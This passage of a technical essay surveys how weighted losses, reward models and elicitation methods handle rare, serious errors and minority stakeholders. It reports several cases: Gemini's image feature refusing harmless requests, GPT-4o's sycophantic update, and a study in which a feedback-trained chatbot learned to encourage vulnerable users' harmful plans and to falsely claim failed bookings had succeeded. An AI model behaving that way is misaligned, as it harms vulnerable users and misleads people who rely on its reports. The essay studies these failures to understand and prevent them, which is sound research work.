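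In a second task, models rated the danger of pilots' mistakes in repeating instructions. Training Llama-3.1-8B with a weighted loss designed around severity raised its share of correct ratings from 24.4% to 93.6%. But the share of cases in which it rated the danger too low, the most worrying kind of error, also rose from 3.1% to 8.0%.

*Baszta* (2026), a project to detect harmful text in Polish, compared two versions of its classifier that differed only in whether the loss gave rarer categories more weight. The version that gave them more weight had a worse result.

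| *Baszta*, average score across categories | Equal weights | More weight on rare categories |
|---|---|---|
| Text like the training data | 0.911 | 0.914 |
| Text from other sources | 0.699 | 0.656 |
| Hate speech, other sources | 0.575 | 0.439 |
| Crime, other sources | 0.965 | 0.984 |

On text from other sources, performance improved for crime and self-harm, the two categories with the most extra weight, but got much worse for hate speech and sexual content. Calibration also got worse. A developer who tested only on text like the training data would have chosen the weighted version.

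Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, gave each example its own cost and measured the share of the total cost that a model's errors incurred. Weighting the loss reduced this share from 4.2% to 3.6% for photographs of injured turkeys, but raised it from 10.4% to 11.1% for photographs of wild and cultivated plants. It made almost no difference for 1.8 million online comments that annotators had rated for toxicity. For the turkey photographs, adjusting the threshold after training did about as well as weighting the loss. Weighting helped more clearly on artificial data in which the inputs almost completely determined the costs.

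They also tried focal loss, and with γ at 2 the share rose to 82–97% on the real datasets. Random guessing would give 50%, so these models did far worse than chance. That may reflect their training more than focal loss in general, since *Baszta* used a mild version without a similar collapse.

Kang and Mussmann based many of their error penalties on agreement between annotators, so misclassifying a comment that divided the annotators carried a small penalty. They warn that this could hide harm to groups with few members among the annotators. If most annotators saw nothing wrong with "Malcolm Ten" and a few found it insulting, the method would treat the case as ambiguous and give it a low penalty.

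Steeper penalties don't reliably improve results. *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation* (2026) tested three sets of loss weights on medical text. For most models, the best set ranged from 0.5 for clearly non-critical cases to 1.5 for clearly critical ones, and a steeper set, from 0.25 to 1.75, did worse. With at least one of the three sets, every model did better than it did with ordinary cross-entropy, but picking the best of three gives the weighted loss an advantage.

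*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) compared five reward scales for training translation models with reinforcement learning. An automatic system marked each word as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error, and each scale turned these marks into rewards.

| Reward for correct, minor, major and critical | Translation quality, English to French |
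|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 86.0 |
| 0, −1, −5, −25 | 86.0 |
| −1, −2, −4, −8 | 85.9 |
| 1, −1, −1, −1 | 85.9 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 87.2 |
| 25, 5, 1, 0 | 82.2 |

The first scale follows a standard way of grading translations, but it brought no improvement. Ramos and colleagues conclude that rewards should change gradually, because abrupt changes make learning unstable. The table only partly supports this, since the scale from −1 to −8 also changes gradually but did no better than the steep one. The sign of the rewards seems to matter too. The scores measure average quality, so they don't show which scale would best prevent critical errors.

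*Speech Recognition With LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a reward for preserving meaning. When the reward was strong, a speech and language pathologist who judged 220 examples found significantly fewer severe errors but more text normalization errors. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the extra errors are mild, although counting wrong words could make the system look worse.

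Group DRO can work poorly for speech recognition. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained speech recognisers on sets of six languages, treating each language as a group. In 7 of 14 settings, the worst language's error rate was higher with group DRO than with ordinary training. The usual loss for these systems tends to be higher for longer recordings, so a system can appear to recognise a language badly because its recordings are long. Group DRO gave Spanish a large weight for this reason, although Spanish was among the best-recognised languages.

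Bartelds and colleagues compared languages on batches of roughly equal total length and slowed the growth of weights that were already large, so that one language couldn't dominate training. With these two changes, the error rate for the worst language fell in all 14 settings, in the best case from 97.2% to 51.4% for Cantonese. The average error rate also fell in 13 of the 14 settings.

These tests are more encouraging about high-stakes information that appears often than about rare contexts. Call signs occurred in 89% of the air traffic instructions, and each language in the main speech experiments had an hour of recordings. None of the tests isolated a rare context within a common label, which Waterbirds did with pictures. A developer with ten X-surnames would probably gain more from collecting more examples than from a better loss formula.

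### Gemini's historical images

A correction can also spread to contexts where the usual answer was right. In February 2024, Google launched a feature in its Gemini app that created images of people. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that the feature produced historically inaccurate pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to create images of white people. Google paused the feature within three weeks. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a note that the responses had "offended our users and shown bias" (Michigan Public, 2024).

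Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world and may want that when they ask for a picture of football players, for example. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

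Raghavan mentions only "tuning", so the case isn't evidence about any particular loss. But the mistake resembles the one that weighting a whole label can cause. Showing a range of people became the new usual answer, which was right for most requests that didn't determine who should appear, but wrong for the less common ones where history or the user's own words did. A test on typical requests could therefore show a clear improvement while every historical picture got worse.

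To catch this, developers have to test a correction on similar cases that should stay the same. Raghavan's post mentions both a case the correction should change, an open request for someone walking a dog, and one it should leave alone, a specific request for "a white veterinarian with a dog". For a speech system, every new test of "Malcolm X" would need a matching test of "Pope Pius X".

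## Can preference data carry costs that annotators do not share?

Someone has to choose the weights in a weighted loss. Nobody could list every mistake a general chatbot might make and assign each a weight, so developers might hope to learn the weights from preference data instead. If annotators reject harmful answers more firmly than clumsy ones, a reward model trained on their choices could learn the difference.

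A *stakeholder* is anyone who bears the consequences of an output, whether or not they annotate. Ashley MacIsaac was a stakeholder in Google's summary about him. An annotator comparing that summary with another might have preferred it because it was short and clear, and would have lost nothing if it was false.

### From choices to scores

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each output a score r and assumes that a person chooses output A over output B with probability

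P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

How often the person chooses A depends only on the difference between the scores. The person chooses A half the time if the scores are equal, 73% of the time if A leads by 1, and 99.995% of the time if A leads by 10.

Training works backwards from choices to scores by minimising cross-entropy loss. With many comparisons of the same two outputs, the model's probability ends up matching the share of people who chose each one. The fitted lead is therefore

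r_A − r_B = ln (share choosing A / share choosing B)

Neither formula has a term for anyone except the person choosing, so a stakeholder's loss counts only as far as thinking about it changes the annotator's choice.

The method can recover how strongly people feel if they all have the same preferences, because the more strongly someone prefers A, the less often they choose B. But when annotators differ, the share choosing A depends both on how many people prefer A and on how strongly they prefer it, so the share alone isn't enough to separate the two.

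### Ninety-five mild preferences and five strong ones

Suppose 100 annotators compare A and B equally often. For 95 of them, A is better by 1 unit. For the other five, A is worse by 50 units, because it would do them serious harm. On average, B is the better output by 1.55 units:

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55

The 95 choose A 73.1% of the time and the five almost never do, so A wins about 69% of the comparisons. The fitted reward is then about 0.82 higher for A, and further training would push the chatbot towards A, even though A does more harm than good.

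| Loss to each of the five from A | Comparisons A wins | A's lead in fitted reward | A's lead in average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 69.7% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 69.5% | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 69.5% | 0.82 | −1.55 |
| 50, but the five don't annotate | 73.1% | 1.00 | −1.55 |

The fitted reward is close to the truth when the losses are small. But losses of 10 and 50 produce almost the same preference data. In a million comparisons, A would win only about two more times if the loss was 10 than if it was 50, even though A is the better output on average at a loss of 10 and the worse one at a loss of 50.

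Recording who made each choice would hardly help. An annotator who would lose 10 units chooses A about once in 22,000 comparisons, and one who would lose 50 never does, so in any realistic amount of data both choose B every time.

If the five don't annotate, A's lead grows to 1, so their votes lowered it by only 0.18. Giving their losses full weight would have lowered it by 2.55. The fitted reward would favour B only if about 32% or more of the annotators bore the large loss, although B is better on average once 2% of them do.

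Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that this is a general tendency. They analyse a simplified case in which each person's preferences are a list of weights on features of the text, and the differences between outputs follow a normal distribution. Standard training then recovers a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight in that average is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person chooses a given output, so the people who are most certain of their choices have the least influence on the result. For a single pair, p(1 − p) is 0.20 for somebody who prefers one output by 1 unit and 0.00005 for somebody who prefers it by 10.

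### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for information that affects an annotator's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood, or instructions.

They imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The company asks customers which answers they prefer, and the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. Most students get slightly more relevant answers, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford college. The reward model's input includes the question and the answer but not the student's income.

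Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when annotators compare every pair of outputs equally often, a standard reward model ranks the outputs by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The resulting ranking can be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose 51 people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 49 people rank them B, C, A. Each person always chooses the answer they rank higher.

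| Invented example | Wins against each rival | Average share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 51% against B, 51% against C | 51% |
| B | 49% against A, 100% against C | 74.5% |
| C | 49% against A, 0% against B | 24.5% |

The reward model scores B highest, although most people prefer A to B. It would do so even if the 51 gained ten times as much from A as anyone gained from B.

Average utility determines the ranking under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model ranks outputs correctly if people's departures from the average are independent across outputs and follow the same reasonably regular distribution for each output. Aouad and colleagues show that the majority picks the output that is better on average if those departures are symmetric. Disagreements about tone or length may roughly meet these conditions.

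When harm is rare and serious, most outputs hurt nobody and a few hurt a small group badly, so individual departures from the average value are lopsided and differ between outputs. In the example of 95 and five, A's value relative to B is 2.55 units above its average for each of the 95 and 48.45 units below it for each of the five.

Better analysis of the same comparisons can't solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any fixed procedure, even with unlimited comparisons, gets some population's average preferences wrong. Populations with different average preferences can make identical choices, so the data don't determine which output is better on average.

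One advantage of Borda count is that it limits how far a few people with extreme views can move the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". If developers asked annotators how much they would lose, anybody could claim a loss of 50. A developer who wants to protect the five therefore needs evidence that their loss is real, and a choice between two outputs doesn't provide it.

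### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible damage by a training method's *distortion*, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that people could get, on average, a fifth of the benefit they might have had.

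They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and use a number β for how reliably choices follow them. When β is 10, for example, a person chooses an output that is better by 0.1 about 73% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many outputs to choose from. This is 1.08 when β is 1, about 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10.

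The proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. Suppose β is 10, and 95.2% of people gain 0.01 from every output except one, which gives them nothing. The other 4.8% gain 1 from that output and nothing from the rest. The special output then has an average utility of about 0.048, five times the 0.0095 of the others. But the minority's strong preference for it exactly offsets the majority's slight preference against it, so every comparison splits 50–50, and a training method can't identify the special output better than chance.

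The usual procedure, which relies on a single reward model, can do worse than this bound. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β when developers require the trained chatbot to stay close to the original model, as they normally do. A method that looks for outputs that no alternative would beat on average reaches the bound.

These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower with ordinary preferences. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees. The method that reaches the bound had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-off group, and a version that accounts for groups lowered it to 1.08. Coffee is a mild test, though, because nobody loses 50 times as much from a bad coffee as others gain from a good one.

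The averages in these results also cover only the people who provide the comparisons. A third party such as MacIsaac isn't among them, so even a distortion of 1 could leave out his losses entirely.

Some contexts may never come up for comparison. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, notes that even well-resourced projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgments. If a context arises once in a million requests, a random sample of 300,000 has about a 74% chance of missing it.

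### How consistent are judgments of harm?

The formal results assume that annotators have definite preferences. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, to question this assumption. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

PluriHarms is more relevant to error costs because its 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words, and in 16.7% of cases an annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it. A developer who took costs from these ratings would have assigned no cost to the version rated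 0.

Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes verdicts towards leniency and isn't just random noise.

That conclusion needs some caution. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale itself may explain part of the link. Removing any group of annotators would also flip some close votes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce better reward models.

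Majority votes discard more information. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. In 43% of the test-set disagreements, they were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive", so they all saw a problem with the post but disagreed about how serious it was.

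The researchers trained three versions of the language model BERT on these labels. The first learned the majority label, the second learned the share of votes for each label, and the third learned to predict each annotator's label and averaged those predictions.

| Agreement with the majority label | Majority labels | Vote shares | Individual annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
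| Posts with a unanimous label | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Posts with disagreement | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |

Some of this gap is unavoidable. When the vote is two to one, an annotator picked at random matches the majority only two-thirds of the time, so 67% is a fairer standard for the last row than 80%. More worryingly, when the model trained on majority labels was wrong about a post that divided annotators between "hate speech" and "offensive", it was on average 71% confident. A program that abstained only when its confidence was low would let many of these mistakes through.

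A two-to-one vote for "offensive" also looks the same whether the third person thought the post was slightly worse or took it as a threat. Muhumuza and colleagues cite Fleisig and others (2023), who argued that the majority may be systematically wrong when the people a statement targets are a minority of the annotators. HateXplain has no information about its annotators' backgrounds, so no one can tell from the dataset whether that happened here.

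Sometimes preference votes instead hide agreement that more than one answer is acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged whether answers to 107 questions about life in Malaysia were acceptable. Each question had three answers, and three participants judged each answer separately. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers had majority support, so keeping only the winner would have discarded at least one answer that most judges accepted. For example, people asked when Malaysia became independent may accept 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

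The 79% figure is weaker evidence of cultural differences than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would have had two or more answers with majority support. The study does show that forcing people to choose one output can make a rival look bad when they would have accepted both. But it doesn't show that the discarded answers mattered much to anyone, and losing one of two acceptable answers does little harm.

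### A preference for familiar wording

Annotators may also add to the bias towards the usual answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested whether people prefer typical text, meaning text to which a language model gives a high probability before any training on preferences. They took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The researchers then fitted

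reward = true usefulness + α × log-probability of the text + noise

If annotators didn't care how typical the text was, α would be about zero. *Verbalized Sampling* reports estimates of 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which language model supplied the probabilities, each with a margin of 0.07. But pairs matched on correctness can still differ in other ways. Conventional wording may be easier to follow, for example, and part of α would then reflect a real advantage.

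Even a modest preference can have a large effect after training. If annotators find two outputs equally useful, training raises the original odds between them to the power 1 + α/k, where α is the strength of the preference and k is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If α and k are equal, the odds are squared, so a model that favoured "ten" over the letter by 999 to 1 would then favour it by about a million to 1. Annotators who had never heard of Malcolm X could produce this effect without deciding that "Malcolm Ten" was right.

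More data of the same kind wouldn't remove such a bias, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out. But it also found that fine-tuning on examples can make a model's outputs either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data, so a collapse into typical answers isn't inevitable.

### The GPT-4o update

Developers can also collect feedback from users, who bear the consequences of the answers they receive. But users may not know those consequences when they give the feedback.

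On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and risky conduct.

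The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the model from being too agreeable. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records what a user thinks of a reply at the time. If the chatbot encourages a user to quit a job in anger, the user may like the reply but regret the decision a month later, and the rating will not reflect that regret.

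The tests before release had the same gap. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched anyway because of the users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Approval rates can hide rare harm just as average accuracy can. If an update turned 1% of users from approving to disapproving, a slight rise in approval among everyone else could easily offset the drop. The OpenAI case shows how feedback can miss harm to a vulnerable minority, but OpenAI gave no figures for how many people its update harmed.

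### When vulnerable users reward the harm

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a worse possibility, that vulnerable users approve of the answers that harm them. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist about temptations such as drugs, violence or theft.

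At first, all the simulated users approved when the chatbot encouraged them. The chatbot had started with safety training and almost never encouraged users, but it learned to within a few rounds.

The researchers then made only some users respond this way. They described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent and preferring sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the researchers didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

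In the example of 95 and five, the people at risk voted against the harmful output but had too little influence. In this case they vote for it, so giving their feedback more weight would make the problem worse. The model also easily distinguishes the rare context from the usual one, and its harmful behavior depends on that distinction.

With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxic language and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so the tests didn't reveal the change. Adding safety preference data improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

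The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, another language model, filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which often helped, but not reliably. In a separate setting, a booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see, and the chatbot had learned to claim that their bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and learned to talk people out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

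The experiment shows what training can do if a few users reward harmful advice, but not how many real users would, because the researchers wrote the flaw into the simulated feedback. Williams and colleagues note that feedback from paid annotators is harder to exploit in this way, since a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge it. The model can therefore learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

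### Judging on behalf of others

The Bradley-Terry model does not require annotators to be selfish. Suppose all 100 annotators in the earlier example knew about the five and judged the outputs by their average effect on everyone. Each would prefer B by 1.55 units and choose it about 82% of the time, and the fitted reward would favour B by exactly 1.55. B would still come out ahead if at least about 37% of the annotators judged this way and the rest considered only the effect on themselves.

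But the annotators would need to know how large the loss is. If they thought each of the five would lose 10 units, they would conclude that A was better by 0.45. They would prefer B only if they estimated the loss at more than 19 units.

Siththaranjan and colleagues provide a partial test of instructed judging. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on each set of choices and a third on both. They then tested all three on pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

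| Choices used for training | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak | Matched annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Instructions for a crime don't endanger the annotator who reads them, because the harm would fall on strangers. Yet the reward model trained on harmlessness choices almost always preferred the safe response, so those choices did reflect harm to other people. The two sets probably also cover different kinds of requests, so the instruction may not explain the whole gap.

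Combining the two sets lost much of the benefit. The third model had no information about which instruction the annotator had followed for each choice, so the instruction became hidden context, and the model preferred the harmful response a quarter of the time. A developer who pays for careful judgments of harm can therefore lose much of their value by mixing them with judgments of something else.

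Other evidence suggests that people can judge on others' behalf, at least when they know what to look for. OpenAI's expert testers noticed a problem that users' votes did not show. The 40 air traffic controllers whose ratings shaped a weighted loss judged dangers to pilots and passengers. The annotators in PluriHarms were inconsistent, but they usually got clear differences right. When one prompt was plainly more harmful than another, they rated the less harmful one more than 15 points higher in only 7.9% of cases.

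All of these people were judging harms that they or their employers already recognised. An instruction to avoid harm wouldn't help an annotator who hears "Malcolm Ten" and doesn't know of Malcolm X. An annotator who does know of him might still think the error is harmless.

### Learning from stated reasons

Annotators could also explain their choices, since picking one recording over another doesn't show why they preferred it. A note such as "X is his surname, and reading it as a number is insulting" might help a reward model detect the same problem with a less famous person.

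Reward models can generalise to some extent without being given reasons. The jailbreaks in the test by Siththaranjan and colleagues came from a different source than the training data and were written to be misleading, but nearly all of them failed against the model trained on harmlessness. However, these jailbreaks were disguised requests for something dangerous, which is a familiar kind of harm.

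HateXplain gives some evidence about one simple kind of reason, because its annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues compared pairs of annotators who disagreed over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. In 58% of these pairs, more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators agreed on what was wrong with the post but not on how bad it was, so a reward model could learn little about the cost from the highlighted words alone.

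Written explanations can give more detail. Chua and colleagues asked participants for a brief reason with every rating, and found that answers that lost the vote often made sense from a local or cultural point of view. But they didn't train a reward model, and Muhumuza and colleagues didn't train theirs on the highlighted words, so neither study tests whether reasons help a model with contexts it hasn't seen. To test this directly, researchers could remove every example of one rare context, train two reward models on the remaining choices, one with the annotators' reasons and one without, and compare how well they handle that context.

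## How else can the costs to particular people be learned?

Developers can ask people to compare whole systems that make different numbers of each mistake, since a choice between two outputs reveals little about how much is at stake. If someone would accept 300 extra misread numerals to prevent one misread surname, but not 1,000, they think a misread surname is between 300 and 1,000 times as bad as a misread numeral. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a method called *metric elicitation*.

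### Finding a cost by comparing error counts

The developer makes many versions of a program by changing the threshold above which the program reads an X as a letter. A person sees the error counts of two versions and picks the better one.

If a misread surname is k times as bad as a misread numeral for a particular person, the best threshold for them is 1/(1 + k). Their favourite threshold t therefore gives the ratio k = (1 − t)/t. Versions get steadily worse for that person as the threshold moves away from t in either direction, so a binary search can find t by discarding half of the remaining range in each round.

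Suppose a developer tests the program on 16,000 strings, and the model's probabilities are accurate and spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

| Threshold for saying the letter | Surnames misread | Numerals misread |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 8,000 |
| 12.5% | 125 | 6,125 |
| 25% | 500 | 4,500 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 75% | 4,500 | 500 |
| 100% | 8,000 | 0 |

A listener might consider a misread surname 9 times as bad as a misread numeral but be unable to state that number. In the first round, the listener compares neighbouring thresholds among 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Moving from 0% to 25% prevents 3,500 misread numerals but causes 500 misread surnames. The listener prefers 0%, which implies that they consider a misread surname more than 7 times as bad as a misread numeral. They also prefer the lower threshold in the other three comparisons, so the search keeps the range from 0% to 50%.

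The second round adds thresholds of 12.5% and 37.5%. Moving from 0% to 12.5% saves 1,875 numerals and misreads 125 surnames. The listener now prefers the higher threshold, so the ratio must be below 15. After five rounds of four comparisons each, the remaining range is about 7.8% to 10.9%. Its midpoint gives a ratio of 9.7, close to the true 9.

Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, and that the method tolerates some mistaken answers. Eight rounds, or 32 comparisons, would be enough for a ratio of 500.

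### Can people answer these questions?

*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test with real people. Ten volunteers aged 25 to 28, only two of whom reported any knowledge of healthcare, compared versions of a program that predicts whether a tumour is malignant. Charts showed how many cancers each version would miss and how many false alarms it would raise among 100 patients. After the search, each volunteer compared 15 more pairs of randomly chosen versions, and the researchers checked how often the ratio they had found predicted the volunteer's choice.

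| How much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm | Volunteers | Choices that the ratio predicted |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 times | 2 | 73% and 87% |
| 6 to 7 times | 6 | 87% to 100% |
| 31 times | 2 | 87% and 100% |

All ten knew which mistake they thought was worse, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They agreed that comparing two versions was easier than naming a number. This is encouraging, although the study didn't compare its method with any other. A high match rate also doesn't show that a ratio is exact, because quite different ratios can lead to the same choice between two random versions.

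The study also couldn't measure ratios above 63, because its search stopped once the remaining range was narrower than 5 percentage points. If a volunteer thought one mistake was 500 times as bad as the other, the study would have recorded a ratio of 63 at most.

The volunteers also judged harm to patients with little information about it. Some said a description of the consequences would have helped, and the researchers recommend describing the financial and emotional effects. Without such a description, the volunteers' answers may be guesses, even if the method measures them precisely.

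Somebody also has to combine the answers when people disagree. The mean of the ten ratios is 10.5, and the median is about 6.6. Averaging the weights that each volunteer's answers implied for the two mistakes gives a ratio of about 5.5. These figures would lead to different thresholds, and the answers don't determine which to use.

People may also overstate a cost to get their way. If the volunteer with the lowest ratio had always chosen the version that missed the fewest cancers, their ratio would have been 63. The average would have risen from 10.5 to 16.6, but the median only to 7. The median limits the effect of exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how extreme the highest answers are, but for the same reason it wouldn't reflect a real cost of 500 borne by one person in ten.

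Another option is to count errors separately for each group. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) extends the method this way and suggests that ethicists or other decision makers could do the comparing. They could then judge that a mistake harms one group more than another, but only for groups the developer had thought to count.

### Choosing a jury

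Developers can also keep annotators' judgments separate and decide later how much weight to give each. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) did this with 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five annotators. They trained a model to predict how each of about 17,000 annotators would rate a new comment. The model used the comment's text, the annotator's identity number, and information such as the annotator's gender, race and political affiliation.

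A developer then chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, such as six women and six men. The program draws 100 juries with that makeup, averages the predicted ratings in each, and takes the median of those averages. If the median is at least 1, the comment counts as toxic.

On the 0-to-4 scale, jury learning's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everyone. The standard model did worst for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12, and jury learning reduced this to 0.65. A version that used annotators' group membership but not their ID numbers had an average error of 0.81 overall, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals.

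Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to choose juries. In the 16 juries they analysed, the share of non-White members was 2.9 times that among the original annotators. These juries changed 13.6% of the decisions on average. Ten moderators said they had favoured groups that the sample comments targeted.

Extra seats can protect a small group, but the rating scale limits how much. If one juror rates a comment 4 and the other eleven rate it 0, the average is 0.33 and the comment doesn't count as toxic. If three jurors rate it 4 and the other nine rate it 0, the average is 1 and it does. A group with a quarter of the seats can therefore get a comment counted as toxic by itself, however small the group is in the population. But since ratings stop at 4, a juror can't record that one comment is 50 times as harmful as another.

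The jury can also depend on the context. In one example, the program adds six women if a post contains "#metoo" and six Black jurors if it contains "#blm". A developer has to write each rule in advance, so a post about an issue the developer overlooked gets the ordinary jury. Affected people may also be missing from the data. The interface doesn't let developers choose a group with too few annotators and prompts them to collect more data.

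Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could leave a relevant group off a jury, by accident or on purpose. They recommend publishing each jury's composition so that stakeholders can challenge it.

Later studies disagree about how much group membership helps predict people's ratings. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a successor to jury learning that matched or beat it on every dataset and trained about twice as fast. Its gains were largest on safety ratings, where annotators often disagreed. But *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found no relevant link between annotators' backgrounds and their ratings. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which single attributes such as age didn't improve predictions, but reports that combinations of attributes did.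 Developers should therefore check a group's predicted ratings against its members' real ones before relying on the predictions.

### Protecting the least satisfied group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to chatbots. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train a chatbot with a reward model. The paper's method trains several reward models. It assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the chatbot to raise the average reward of whichever group has the lowest, much as group DRO lowers the average loss of whichever group has the highest.

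The test used three pairs of simulated groups with conflicting preferences. GPT-4 played the annotators and also judged whether the trained chatbot's answers were better than the original model's. The table shows results for the group that was the minority in the 10-to-1 mixture.

| Answers judged better than the original model's | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10-to-1 majority |
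|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second pair | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third pair | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The last column shows how badly a single reward model can serve a minority. But MaxMin-RLHF apparently learned from equal groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. MaxMin-RLHF's advantage there is 2 to 8 percentage points on a test of only 50 prompts, which is small enough to be due to chance.

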